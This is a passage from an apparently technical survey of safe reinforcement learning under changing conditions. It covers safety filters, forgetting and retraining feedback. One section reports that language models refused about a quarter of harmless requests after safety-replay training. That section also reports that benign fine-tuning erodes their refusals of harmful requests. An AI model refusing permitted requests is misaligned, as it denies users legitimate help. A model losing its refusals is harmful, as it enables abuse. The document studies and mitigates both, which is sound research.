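Marvel was within the cost limit at both checkpoints on all six tasks. Direct fine-tuning used the same controller to set the cost penalty, so pre-alignment accounts for the difference. On BallRun, however, training from scratch ended with slightly higher reward than Marvel at almost the same cost.

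The checkpoints also leave out the start of fine-tuning, when the cost could spike. When fine-tuning on CarRun started from another offline algorithm's policy, the cost rose from 17 to 60 in the first fifth of training before falling back to 19. A Lagrangian method can correct an excess only after it occurs, so a limit that matters from the first live trip needs some other protection.

Even when this kind of fine-tuning works, it uses up the safety margin. The method lets the cost rise as far as the limit, and in four of the six tasks Marvel ended with a higher cost than the original policy. On BallCircle, the original policy would have stayed within the limit even if a change in the environment had raised its cost by 80%. The fine-tuned policy, with a cost of 19.8, would exceed the limit after an increase of just over 1%.

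The price controller would respond to such an increase whatever its cause, since it uses the measured cost. But if no policy can meet the limit any more, the integral term keeps growing. With a weight of 0.001 and a cost stuck at 25, it adds 5 to the price over 1,000 updates, and the robot then stays too cautious long after conditions improve.

### Practising in a world model

Doing less of the learning live can reduce the harm it causes. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a robot's policy using a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next state, reward and cost from camera images. The policy can practise on predicted trips, so it needs fewer real ones.

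FOSP also estimates u, the probability that the current policy will break a safety rule at some point after a given state. Leaving out scaling factors and a further penalty, it scores an action by

(1 − u) × reward advantage − u × cost advantage.

Suppose speeding up has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. In a safe state with u = 0.1, speeding up scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. Close to an obstacle, with u = 0.9, it scores 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. The balance between reward and safety thus depends on the state, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state.

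During fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one beside it. Both policies propose an action at every step, and the system chooses between them at random, with a higher probability for the action that has the better balance of estimated reward and cost. The system can therefore still use the old policy's actions if the new policy is still poor.

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five simulated navigation tasks with hazards, with 500,000 live steps of fine-tuning. SafeDreamer, in the last column, is an earlier safe method that also uses a world model.

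| Task | FOSP reward, before → after | FOSP cost, before → after | SafeDreamer after: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 19.2 / 0.02 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 10.7 / 4.5 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 10.3 / 0.12 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 12.7 / 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 9.8 / 0.09 |

Here fine-tuning raised the reward and lowered the cost on every task. A similar method without safety constraints earned more reward, but its average cost was about 170.

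The results on a real robot arm were less reassuring. The arm had to reach a target without touching obstacles, and both targets and obstacles differed from those in the logs. On three such tasks, with 20 trials of each at every stage, it hit an obstacle in 53% of trials before fine-tuning, 42% during it and 23% afterwards, while its success rate rose from 30% to 58%. That is a clear improvement after only 40 updates, but the arm was not safe in any ordinary sense, because it collided often while learning and still did so in almost a quarter of trials afterwards.

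FOSP also depends on what the logs contain. When most of the logged data were safe, the policy became too aggressive and often broke the constraints, because the world model had been trained on too few violations to predict them. The logs of a cautious deployed policy are likely to contain too few violations as well.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy offline that takes target returns as input. After deployment, the method cautiously adjusts only these targets using live data and leaves the policy itself unchanged.

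### A filter that checks every action

A runtime filter, such as the shields described earlier, can prevent a collision rather than just penalize it. If the filter is correct, its safety guarantee holds for any policy, including one that has just been updated.

The difficulty is deciding which actions are unsafe, because a robot can be doomed long before it hits anything. A *reachability value function* measures how well a state can still be kept safe. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, define it through a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance:

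V(x) is the smallest future distance to failure, starting from state x, when the controller maximizes this distance and the disturbance minimizes it.

The controller can keep the system safe if V is positive, but if V is negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

For a robot driving straight towards a rack, V has a simple formula. A robot with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop, so its margin is

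V = distance to the rack − v² / (2a).

A robot moving at 4 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If a rack is 3 metres away, the robot has a margin of 1 metre. If the rack is 1.5 metres away, the margin is −0.5 metres, and a collision is certain even though the robot hasn't touched anything yet.

Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and brakes fully whenever the proposed action would make the margin negative. At 2.5 metres from the rack, the policy proposes to keep going. A tenth of a second later the robot would be 2.1 metres away with a margin of 0.1 metres, so the filter allows it. At 2.3 metres, the same action would leave a margin of −0.1 metres, so the filter brakes and the robot stops 0.3 metres from the rack.

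### Learning behind a filter

The filter keeps the robot from hitting the rack, but it can disrupt learning. The critic may overestimate the value of driving at full speed near the rack. Since the filter always blocks that action, no live trip can correct the estimate, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *GUARDIAN* with a method called RLPD-GX. A learner proposes actions freely, and a "guardian" replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. In the braking example at 2.3 metres, the nearest permitted action is to brake at about 1 m/s², since that is enough to keep the margin positive for the next tenth of a second. The critic's training targets also include only permitted actions, so they match what the system will do.

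*Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents the same method, with a nearly identical abstract, the same headline score and three of the same four authors. The two papers are evidently versions of one work, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The newer title suggests a stronger result than Cai and colleagues prove. They show that each round of ideal value updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the best values achievable with permitted actions. Whether those actions are safe depends on a rule the designer supplies. The proof also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action, an assumption that fails for a robot already too close to the rack to stop.

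On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play in each, RLPD-GX averaged 3.02, where 1 is human performance. RLPD, the method from Ball and colleagues that it extends, averaged 2.07. In a safety test on the game Seaquest, RLPD-GX still violated the safety constraints, but its median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative.

One experiment removed the guardian from the critic's targets but kept it for the actions. On three games, the altered system ran about as long as the full one before its first violation, but its scores collapsed midway through training as the critic's errors grew. A system can apparently stay within its safety constraints while its task performance deteriorates, so operators need to monitor performance separately.

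### When the filter is out of date

A filter protects against policy shift but not against environment shift, because it relies on its own model of the environment. In the braking example, suppose spilled oil halves the grip, so the robot can decelerate at only 2 m/s². Its stopping distance from 4 m/s doubles to 4 metres.

| Distance to the rack at 4 m/s | Margin according to the old filter | True margin |
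|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 3 m | 1 m | −1 m |
| 2.3 m | 0.3 m | −1.7 m |

The old filter still starts braking only at 2.3 metres, so the robot hits the rack at 2.6 m/s. The filter applied its rule correctly, but the proof that the rule was safe holds only for the old floor.

Letting the policy change freely makes such an error more dangerous. Suppose the original pessimistic policy slowed to 2 m/s as it approached the rack and began its final braking 2.3 metres away. On the oily floor the robot needs 1 metre to stop from that speed, so it stops in time even though the filter is wrong. Fine-tuning then teaches the robot to arrive at 4 m/s and leave the braking to the filter, because that saves time. This update seemed harmless while the filter was correct, but it removed the slow approach and early braking that would have kept the robot safe despite the filter's error.

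The designer could assume the lowest plausible grip from the start, which amounts to widening the uncertainty set. The robot would then have to brake 4 metres before every rack, even on a dry floor. Avoiding this permanent slowdown requires updating the filter when the floor conditions change.

### Looking up a new filter

Borquez and colleagues treat each parameter that might change, such as wind strength or steering power, as an extra state variable that stays constant over time. Before deployment, a neural network learns V for every combination of state and parameters, so the system can look up the new margin as soon as a parameter changes. The braking formula already allows this, since the operator only has to insert the new value of a, but more complicated systems rarely have a formula.

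In one simulation, a vehicle is avoiding a pursuer when an engine failure halves its maximum turn rate. With the old filter, the vehicle continues towards its goal, starts to evade too late, and collides. With the updated filter, it starts evading immediately and narrowly escapes, but only because the engine recovers in time. The failure had left the vehicle in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision, so no filter could have guaranteed its safety.

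Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned function, which only approximates the true V, and they tested it only in simulation. They also leave open how to handle uncertainty about the parameter and changes that no parameter describes.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured how much an error in the parameter matters. Their filter keeps a car on a track, and its value function takes tyre grip, the size of possible disturbances and the shape of the track ahead as inputs. They trained it for grip coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0.

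In simulation, a filter built only for a grip of 0.92 worked at that grip, but at 0.6 the car left the track in every run. The adaptable filter, when given the correct grip, had no violations at any grip tested, even on 11 tracks it had not been trained on. On those tracks, it was only slightly slower than filters rebuilt for each track, by at most 0.09 m/s.

Sahin and colleagues then gave the filter the wrong grip on purpose, with 30 runs for each combination of true and assumed grip.

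| True grip | Assumed grip | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

Errors of up to about 0.10 in the assumed grip did no harm, but when the true grip was 0.92, an error of 0.30 in either direction raised the violation rate to roughly 90%. Surprisingly, assuming too little grip is also dangerous, so pessimism about a parameter is not always the safe choice. In the braking example, it only makes the robot stop early. A car in a bend has no such simple safe action, and corrections suited to a slippery road can take it off the track when the tyres grip better than expected.

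In the hardware test, Sahin and colleagues put the filter in a full-size electric car and told a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time and kept the car inside the track in every session. But the grip conditions were mild. The surface was always dry, and the assumed grip ranged only from 0.80 to 1.00 around an estimated true value of 0.92, all within the tolerance found in simulation. The filter constrains only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the edge without counting as a violation.

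Sahin and colleagues call their value function uncertified because the evidence for it is empirical. For a single grip, the true violation rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence, after 30 runs without a violation.

### Recomputing the filter on the move

A lookup only works for changes that the designers foresaw. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that instead recomputes the filter during operation. It starts from the existing value function because most of it is usually still right. On a grid of states, the algorithm lowers a state's value wherever the best available action can't stop the margin from shrinking under the worst disturbance, and it repeats this until the values stop changing.

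Tonkens and colleagues offer several versions. RefineCBF recalculates the whole grid and can enlarge the safe region when conditions improve. HJ-Patch is much faster because it recalculates only states near the edge of the safe region, but it can't enlarge that region.

If RefineCBF's calculation converges in an environment that has stopped changing, the result is provably a safe value function for the model in use. For HJ-Patch and a more cautious version of RefineCBF, the set of unsafe states marked as safe provably never grows from one step to the next while the environment stays fixed.

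A partly recalculated filter can still let the robot crash, even if it has fewer errors than the old one. In the braking example, the old filter requires 2 metres of braking distance at 4 m/s, and the correct one requires 4 metres. Halfway through the recalculation, the filter might require 3 metres. A robot that starts braking 3 metres from the rack still hits it at 2 m/s, compared with 2.8 m/s under the old filter. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that the change may make the system's current state unsafe, and that their theorem doesn't cover that case.

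Speed matters for the same reason. In their simulations, the filter checked actions 50 times a second, but the value function typically changed only one to three times a second. At 4 m/s, the warehouse robot travels 1.3 to 4 metres between updates.

The simulations nevertheless show a benefit. A wheeled robot with a short-range sensor had to avoid obstacles it discovered on the way. Recomputing the filter from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. Combining separate filters, each correct for one obstacle, also led to collisions, because avoiding one obstacle can steer the robot into another. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor, and a communication delay may explain the one failure. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough. Tonkens and colleagues also report successful adaptation to new obstacles and wind on real ground vehicles and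 quadcopters.

| Work | What is proved | What is only measured | What the filter must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borquez and colleagues | Nothing about the learned function | Avoided collisions in simulation | The value of each changed parameter |
| Sahin and colleagues | Nothing about the learned function | No violations at the correct grip; a full-size car stayed on a dry track | The grip, to within about 0.1 in simulation |
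| Tonkens and colleagues | A safe result once the calculation settles | Avoided collisions during adaptation, in simulation and on hardware | New obstacles, control limits and disturbance bounds |

### Finding out what has changed

Every entry in the last column must come from another source. A theorem about the recalculated filter doesn't help if the operator enters the old grip value, because the calculation then converges to the old, wrong answer.

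The robot could detect the error by comparing predicted and actual margins. On a floor with the assumed grip, full braking keeps the margin constant. On the oily floor, the old filter's margin falls from 0.3 to 0.1 metres in the first tenth of a second of braking, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. But by then the robot is 1.9 metres from the rack and needs 3.6 metres to stop.

Earlier evidence is hard to get from cautious driving. If the robot never brakes harder than 1 m/s², it slows down the same way on dry and oily floors, so it can't tell from its data whether its maximum braking is 4 or 2 m/s². This is the same problem as the shortcut that a pessimistic policy never takes. The robot has to brake hard to measure the grip, and it needs at least 4 metres of clear space ahead to do that safely at 4 m/s on a floor that might be oily.

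## Does the policy stay safe under the old conditions after it adapts?

Suppose the robot finds enough clear space to measure the grip, then spends two weeks learning to drive on the oily floor. When someone cleans the floor, the old conditions return, but the robot no longer runs the policy that the operator certified for them. An operator who knows the floor is dry can reload the old policy. If nobody notices the change, or if some aisles are oily and others dry, the updated policy has to be safe in both conditions.

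Neural networks are bad at staying safe under old conditions because of *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one. A lookup table with one entry per situation wouldn't have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the others alone. In a network, the same parameters determine the action probabilities in every state. Training on the oily floor adjusts them to improve the policy there, with no data from the dry floor to counteract the changes. The resulting danger comes only from policy shift, since the dry floor hasn't changed since the operator issued the certificate.

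### A soft penalty on forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a common remedy. It makes it expensive to change the parameters that mattered most for the old task. Training on the new task minimises

loss on the new task + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate Fᵢ, the designer runs the old policy on the old task and records its actions. Fᵢ is the average squared slope of the logarithm of those actions' probabilities with respect to θᵢ. If a small change in the parameter hardly affects the probabilities, Fᵢ is close to zero and the parameter can move freely.

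Suppose a parameter is 0 after the old task, and the loss on the new task is ½k(θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4. The combined loss is then lowest at θ = 4k/(k + λF). With k = 1, an unimportant parameter with λF = 0.01 moves to 3.96, while an important one with λF = 9 moves only to 0.4. But if the new task's loss is much steeper, with k = 81, the important parameter moves to 3.6 despite the penalty.

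The importance measure also reflects only how much a parameter influences behaviour, not how much harm that behaviour could do. A parameter that influences behaviour only in a doorway the robot passes through once in 1,000 steps gets a thousandth of the importance of one with the same influence at every step.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, built three simulated benchmarks to measure whether policies stay safe while tasks change and return. In the first, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah has to run as far as possible without exceeding about 3.2 m/s. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back. The second does the same to a four-legged robot, which loses two legs at a time. In the third, a robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer,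 then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the benchmark measures unsafe behavior at each step by the mug's tilt in degrees.

The main proposal, Safe EWC, trains with PPO on the reward minus five times the cost and adds the EWC penalty. The table shows some of the HalfCheetah results, averaged over five random seeds and all tasks. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a share of the total improvement on that task.

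| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

CPO, the trust-region method with a cost limit, kept costs low but lost more than half of its gains when a task returned. Safe EWC forgot much less and had the lowest cost, but the standard deviation of that cost was 452, so its cost advantage over CPO is uncertain.

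It's also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding EWC to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.24, and the improvement came only once the reward included the cost. Coursey and colleagues didn't test that cost-adjusted reward without EWC. They also moved the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, and every result was identical to PPO with EWC. They suggest the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation is that a measured cost is a fixed number by the time training uses it, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the direction of the update.

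A second method, CF-EWC, gave less protection to parameters associated with costly behaviour, so that training could change them more easily. The cost barely fell, to 6,294, because the reward still favoured speeding.

The running tasks are a weak test of whether a policy forgets safety, because a robot that has forgotten how to run can't break a speed limit. The tasks with the mug are a better test. CPO's costs spiked when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. This could be due to the new task alone, since CPO had never practised pushing the button near a mug. But costs spiked again when the button task came back later in the sequence, after CPO had trained on it for two million steps, which is good evidence that CPO had forgotten how to do the task safely.

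Safe EWC avoided these spikes but succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. Its total cost was about 25,000, compared with 69,000 for CPO and 112,000 for PPO. Another safe method had a cost of only about 18,000 but succeeded 1% of the time. An arm that accomplishes little will seldom knock over a mug, so a low cost here may show little about what the policy has retained. In the training curves across the benchmarks, violations generally rose at the start of each new task, even with Safe EWC.

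Two assumptions in the benchmark also favour the methods. The first is that the algorithm knows when each task begins, which EWC needs to save the old parameters at the right moment. The second is that safety is a soft constraint, so some violations are acceptable.

### A box that every update must stay in

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the soft penalty with a hard limit. Before training on the new task, the method finds a range for each parameter such that any combination of values within these ranges gives a policy that is safe on the old task. The ranges form a box around the old policy, and training can move the parameters anywhere inside it.

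The designer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice, and the rule marks every move into a hole. The method lists each state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in that state. It needs no other information about the transition probabilities.

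In every listed state, the most probable action must be safe. This condition is awkward to optimise because the most probable action changes abruptly when another overtakes it. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability of all the safe actions, which changes smoothly. This total must meet a threshold, which may need to be higher than a simple majority.

Suppose the robot can safely stop or turn, while driving on is unsafe.

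| Stop | Turn | Drive on | Total for safe actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Stop (safe) |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Drive on (unsafe) |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Stop or turn (safe) |

The second policy has a higher total than the first but makes the wrong choice, because the safe actions split their probability. To rule this out, let M be the number of safe actions and p their total probability. The most probable safe action has a probability of at least p/M, and no unsafe action can exceed 1 − p. A safe action must therefore come first if

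p/M > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > M/(1 + M).

With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3, and the policy in the last row of the table passes. With three, the threshold is 3/4. SafeAdapt finds the largest M in any listed state and applies its threshold to every listed state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some safe policies fail it, including the one in the first row.

To find a box of safe policies, defined by a range for each network weight, the method has to show that the threshold holds for infinitely many policies at once. It uses *interval bound propagation*, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a one-layer network with two inputs, 1 and 2, in some state. The safe action has weights of 1.0 and 0.5, so its score is 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. The unsafe action has weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so its score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0. If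 every weight may move by up to 0.1, the safe score ranges from 1.7 to 2.3 and the unsafe score from 0.7 to 1.3. Every policy in this box picks the safe action, since even the lowest safe score is higher than the highest unsafe one. If the weights may move by up to 0.2, the ranges become 1.4 to 2.6 and 0.4 to 1.6, which overlap, so the method can't prove that every policy in the larger box picks the safe action.

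An optimiser searches for the largest box that passes this check in every listed state, with a separate width for each parameter. The method combines worst cases that can't all occur together, so in deeper networks the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones. The box is still valid but smaller than it could be.

The policy trains on the new task as usual, in this case with PPO. After each step, the method clips every parameter to its allowed range. For example, if a parameter started at 0.50 with a range of ±0.10 and an update would move it to 0.68, the method sets it to 0.60.

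A single calculation covers every policy that training can reach, including intermediate ones, so the updates don't need separate tests. Small updates also can't add up to a large change, because the box stays centred on the original policy.

### What happened on the ice

Anisimov and colleagues trained policies on one layout of holes and then adapted them to another, with ten random seeds.

| Policy, four-by-four Frozen Lake | Old task: dangerous states with a safe choice | Old task: safe trajectories | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
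|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Without constraints, adapted policies still made a safe choice in 88% of the dangerous states, yet nine of the ten fell into a hole on the old layout. One wrong move is enough if it lies on the agent's route, so a policy can be safe in most states and still be almost certain to fail. SafeAdapt kept every trajectory safe and still solved the new task. One of its ten policies no longer reached the old goal, but the certificate only covers safety, not reaching the goal.

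The gap remained on larger grids. On an eight-by-eight lake, 100% of SafeAdapt's trajectories were safe on the old task, compared with 12% of EWC's and none of the unconstrained policies'. The other two methods reached 100% success on the new task, but SafeAdapt's success rate fell to 88%, possibly because the box left too little room to learn.

Frozen Lake makes the problem easier because the policy's input includes a label for the current task. The network can learn different responses to the same square for the old lake and the new lake. The proof covers the policy's behaviour when the label correctly identifies the old lake. In a warehouse, someone would have to switch the label whenever the floor changed, so the difficulty of detecting the change would remain.

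In a second environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and it gets no such label. SafeAdapt again chose safe actions in all the dangerous states, while the other two methods did so in 93% of them. But every method's trajectories were safe, so the certificate protected only against mistakes in states the policies never reached in the test runs.

### The limits of the proof

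The theorem guarantees safety only on the old task. The agent can still fall into holes while it learns, and the box might not contain a policy that can perform the new task.

It also requires a finite list of states with at least one safe action in each, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has no such list. The labels cover only an action's immediate result, so they don't mark the action that brings a robot too close to a rack to stop, and the designer would have to add that label. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving such labels from a shield, one of the runtime filters described earlier.

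Finally, the agent must be *greedy*, meaning that it always takes its most probable action. Learning algorithms such as PPO usually draw actions at random to explore. If two safe actions have a combined probability just above 2/3, such a policy could still take the unsafe action almost a third of the time. The proof therefore doesn't apply if the old conditions return while the robot is still exploring.

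### Do language models keep refusing after ordinary fine-tuning?

Nobody can list every dangerous state of a language model, so the evidence for language models is experimental. Experiments usually measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The test requests stay the same before and after training, so any change in compliance comes from policy shift alone.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34–59% after 200 training steps on general instructions and answers. Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.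 Fine-tuning all the weights instead raised compliance to 54–84%.

Training on three sets of general instructions caused most of the loss of safety, while maths problems and medical questions usually caused little. But maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23–35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same maths dataset, in Llama-3.1-8B among others, so even narrow, harmless data can make a model less safe. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the damage can reach its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

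Fine-tuned models may still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests after their refusal weakens, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for the change. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to each original model's internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last position before the answer begins, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

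The information about harm therefore seems to have still been present but to have had less influence on the state from which the answer starts, though the experiment measured only correlations. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the first separation also fell, to a median of 84% where refusal had weakened. A monitor that reads the activations at the end of the request might still work after an update weakens the model's refusals.

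### What limits the loss

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applied standard remedies for catastrophic forgetting to three language models, including EWC with the safety training as the old task. Every remedy reduced harmful compliance compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The best was a form of replay, which mixes stored safety examples into the new training data. This form trains the model to reproduce the original model's scores for each possible next word in those examples.

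Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, distinguished two ways of using such examples. *Exposure* trains the model on refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. *Distillation* trains it to match the original model's scores. They fine-tuned two models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

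| Training | Mistral-7B: complies with harmful requests | Mistral-7B: refuses harmless ones | Llama-3-8B: complies with harmful requests | Llama-3-8B: refuses harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With exposure | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

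Distillation worked well for Llama, which was already fairly safe. For Mistral, it mostly preserved the original model's behavior, which was to comply with half of harmful requests. Exposure made both models much safer than the originals, but they then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13% to 66%. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who measured only those would have missed both the compliance with harmful requests and the refusals of harmless ones.

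Llama's final compliance also depended on the order of the tasks. When training covered only the tasks, compliance ranged from 20% to 52% across the six possible orders and was highest when the science questions came last. A safety test after one update is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same update would be later in a sequence.

Another approach changes the original safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are easy to overwrite because they have so little to do with the request. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful instructions began with the same few words. The researchers trained models to explain why the particular request was harmful, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning.

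| Share of harmful answers | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock refusals | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, specific explanations | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B, stock refusals | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, specific explanations | 11% | 70% |

The explanations gave better results at both stages, but most of the final advantage existed from the start. Mistral lost a further 60 points with explanations and 63 without them, while Qwen lost slightly more with them. A third combination of model and data supports the argument better, with a loss of 26 points instead of 38, though 61% of the final answers were still harmful.

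The method of fine-tuning may matter more. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths and coding. The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty. On average, the rate of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and fell by 3 points with reinforcement learning.

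Their explanation uses the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. If every answer to a harmful request earns zero reward, the formula leaves the probabilities of those answers unchanged. More generally, safety doesn't change if success and safety are statistically independent. But the formula describes an ideal policy that can treat every prompt separately. A real network shares parameters between prompts, which is why forgetting happens.

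The averages also make reinforcement learning look slightly safer than it is. Some of the models in that group had little or no safety training to lose, and one of them improved by 25 points on the largest set of harmful prompts. The supervised models came from other teams and were trained on different data. But all the 32-billion-parameter models started from the same Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the prompts in that set. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.7%, and the two supervised versions reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

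## What if the environment reacts to each update?

In the experiments on forgetting, the old tasks stayed the same whatever the policy learned. In a reactive environment, deploying a new policy changes the task, because customers, competitors or pedestrians respond to it. A test on data gathered under the old policy therefore compares the candidate with the baseline in an environment that deploying the candidate will change.

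### A price cut that passes its test

Suppose an online shop and its only rival both charge $10 for the same product. If the shop charges p and the rival charges q, the shop sells 100 − 10p + 5q units a day. It currently sells 50 units and takes in $500 a day. Its pricing policy occasionally tries another price for a day, and the rival ignores these brief trials. The logs therefore correctly show that, while the rival charges $10, the shop would take in the most, $562.50 a day, by charging $7.50.

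The shop adopts the new price and the rival soon matches it, so revenue falls to $468.75. The shop then retrains on fresh data and cuts its price again.

| Update | New price | Revenue before | Revenue the test predicts | Revenue once the rival matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.50 | $500.00 | $562.50 | $468.75 |
| 2 | $6.88 | $468.75 | $472.66 | $451.17 |
| 3 | $6.72 | $451.17 | $451.42 | $446.17 |

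Each update passes its test but leaves the shop worse off. More data wouldn't help, because the logs are already an accurate record of the old market. Importance sampling, trust-region bounds and the conformal method of Prinster and colleagues all assume a fixed market, while SPIN assumes that any change in the market has outside causes.

### When repeated retraining settles

The shop's price approaches $6.67, where retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this happens. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their main theorem uses three quantities:

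- ε is the sensitivity of the environment. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning its minimum curvature. (It is not the discount factor here.)

If the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. This moves the minimum of the loss by at most εβ/γ, where γ is larger when the loss rises more steeply around its minimum. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ε < γ/β.

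In the pricing example, the rival matches every dollar, so ε = 1. With negative revenue as the loss, β = 5 and γ = 20, which gives a ratio of 0.25. (The formal definition of β also covers changes in the parameters, but this step of the proof doesn't need that part.) The table shows the largest possible distance for two other ratios, starting from a distance of 1.

| Rounds of retraining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
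|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| εβ/γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| εβ/γ = 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 6.19 |

At 1.2, retraining may still settle, because the ratio is only an upper limit. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that it can fail to converge whenever the ratio is 1 or more. In one of their examples, the environment always does the opposite of what the model predicts, and retraining alternates between two answers forever. Something similar could happen in the warehouse if workers gather in whichever aisle the robot uses. The robot retrains to avoid the crowd, the workers follow, and it has to retrain again.

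### A stable policy need not be a good one

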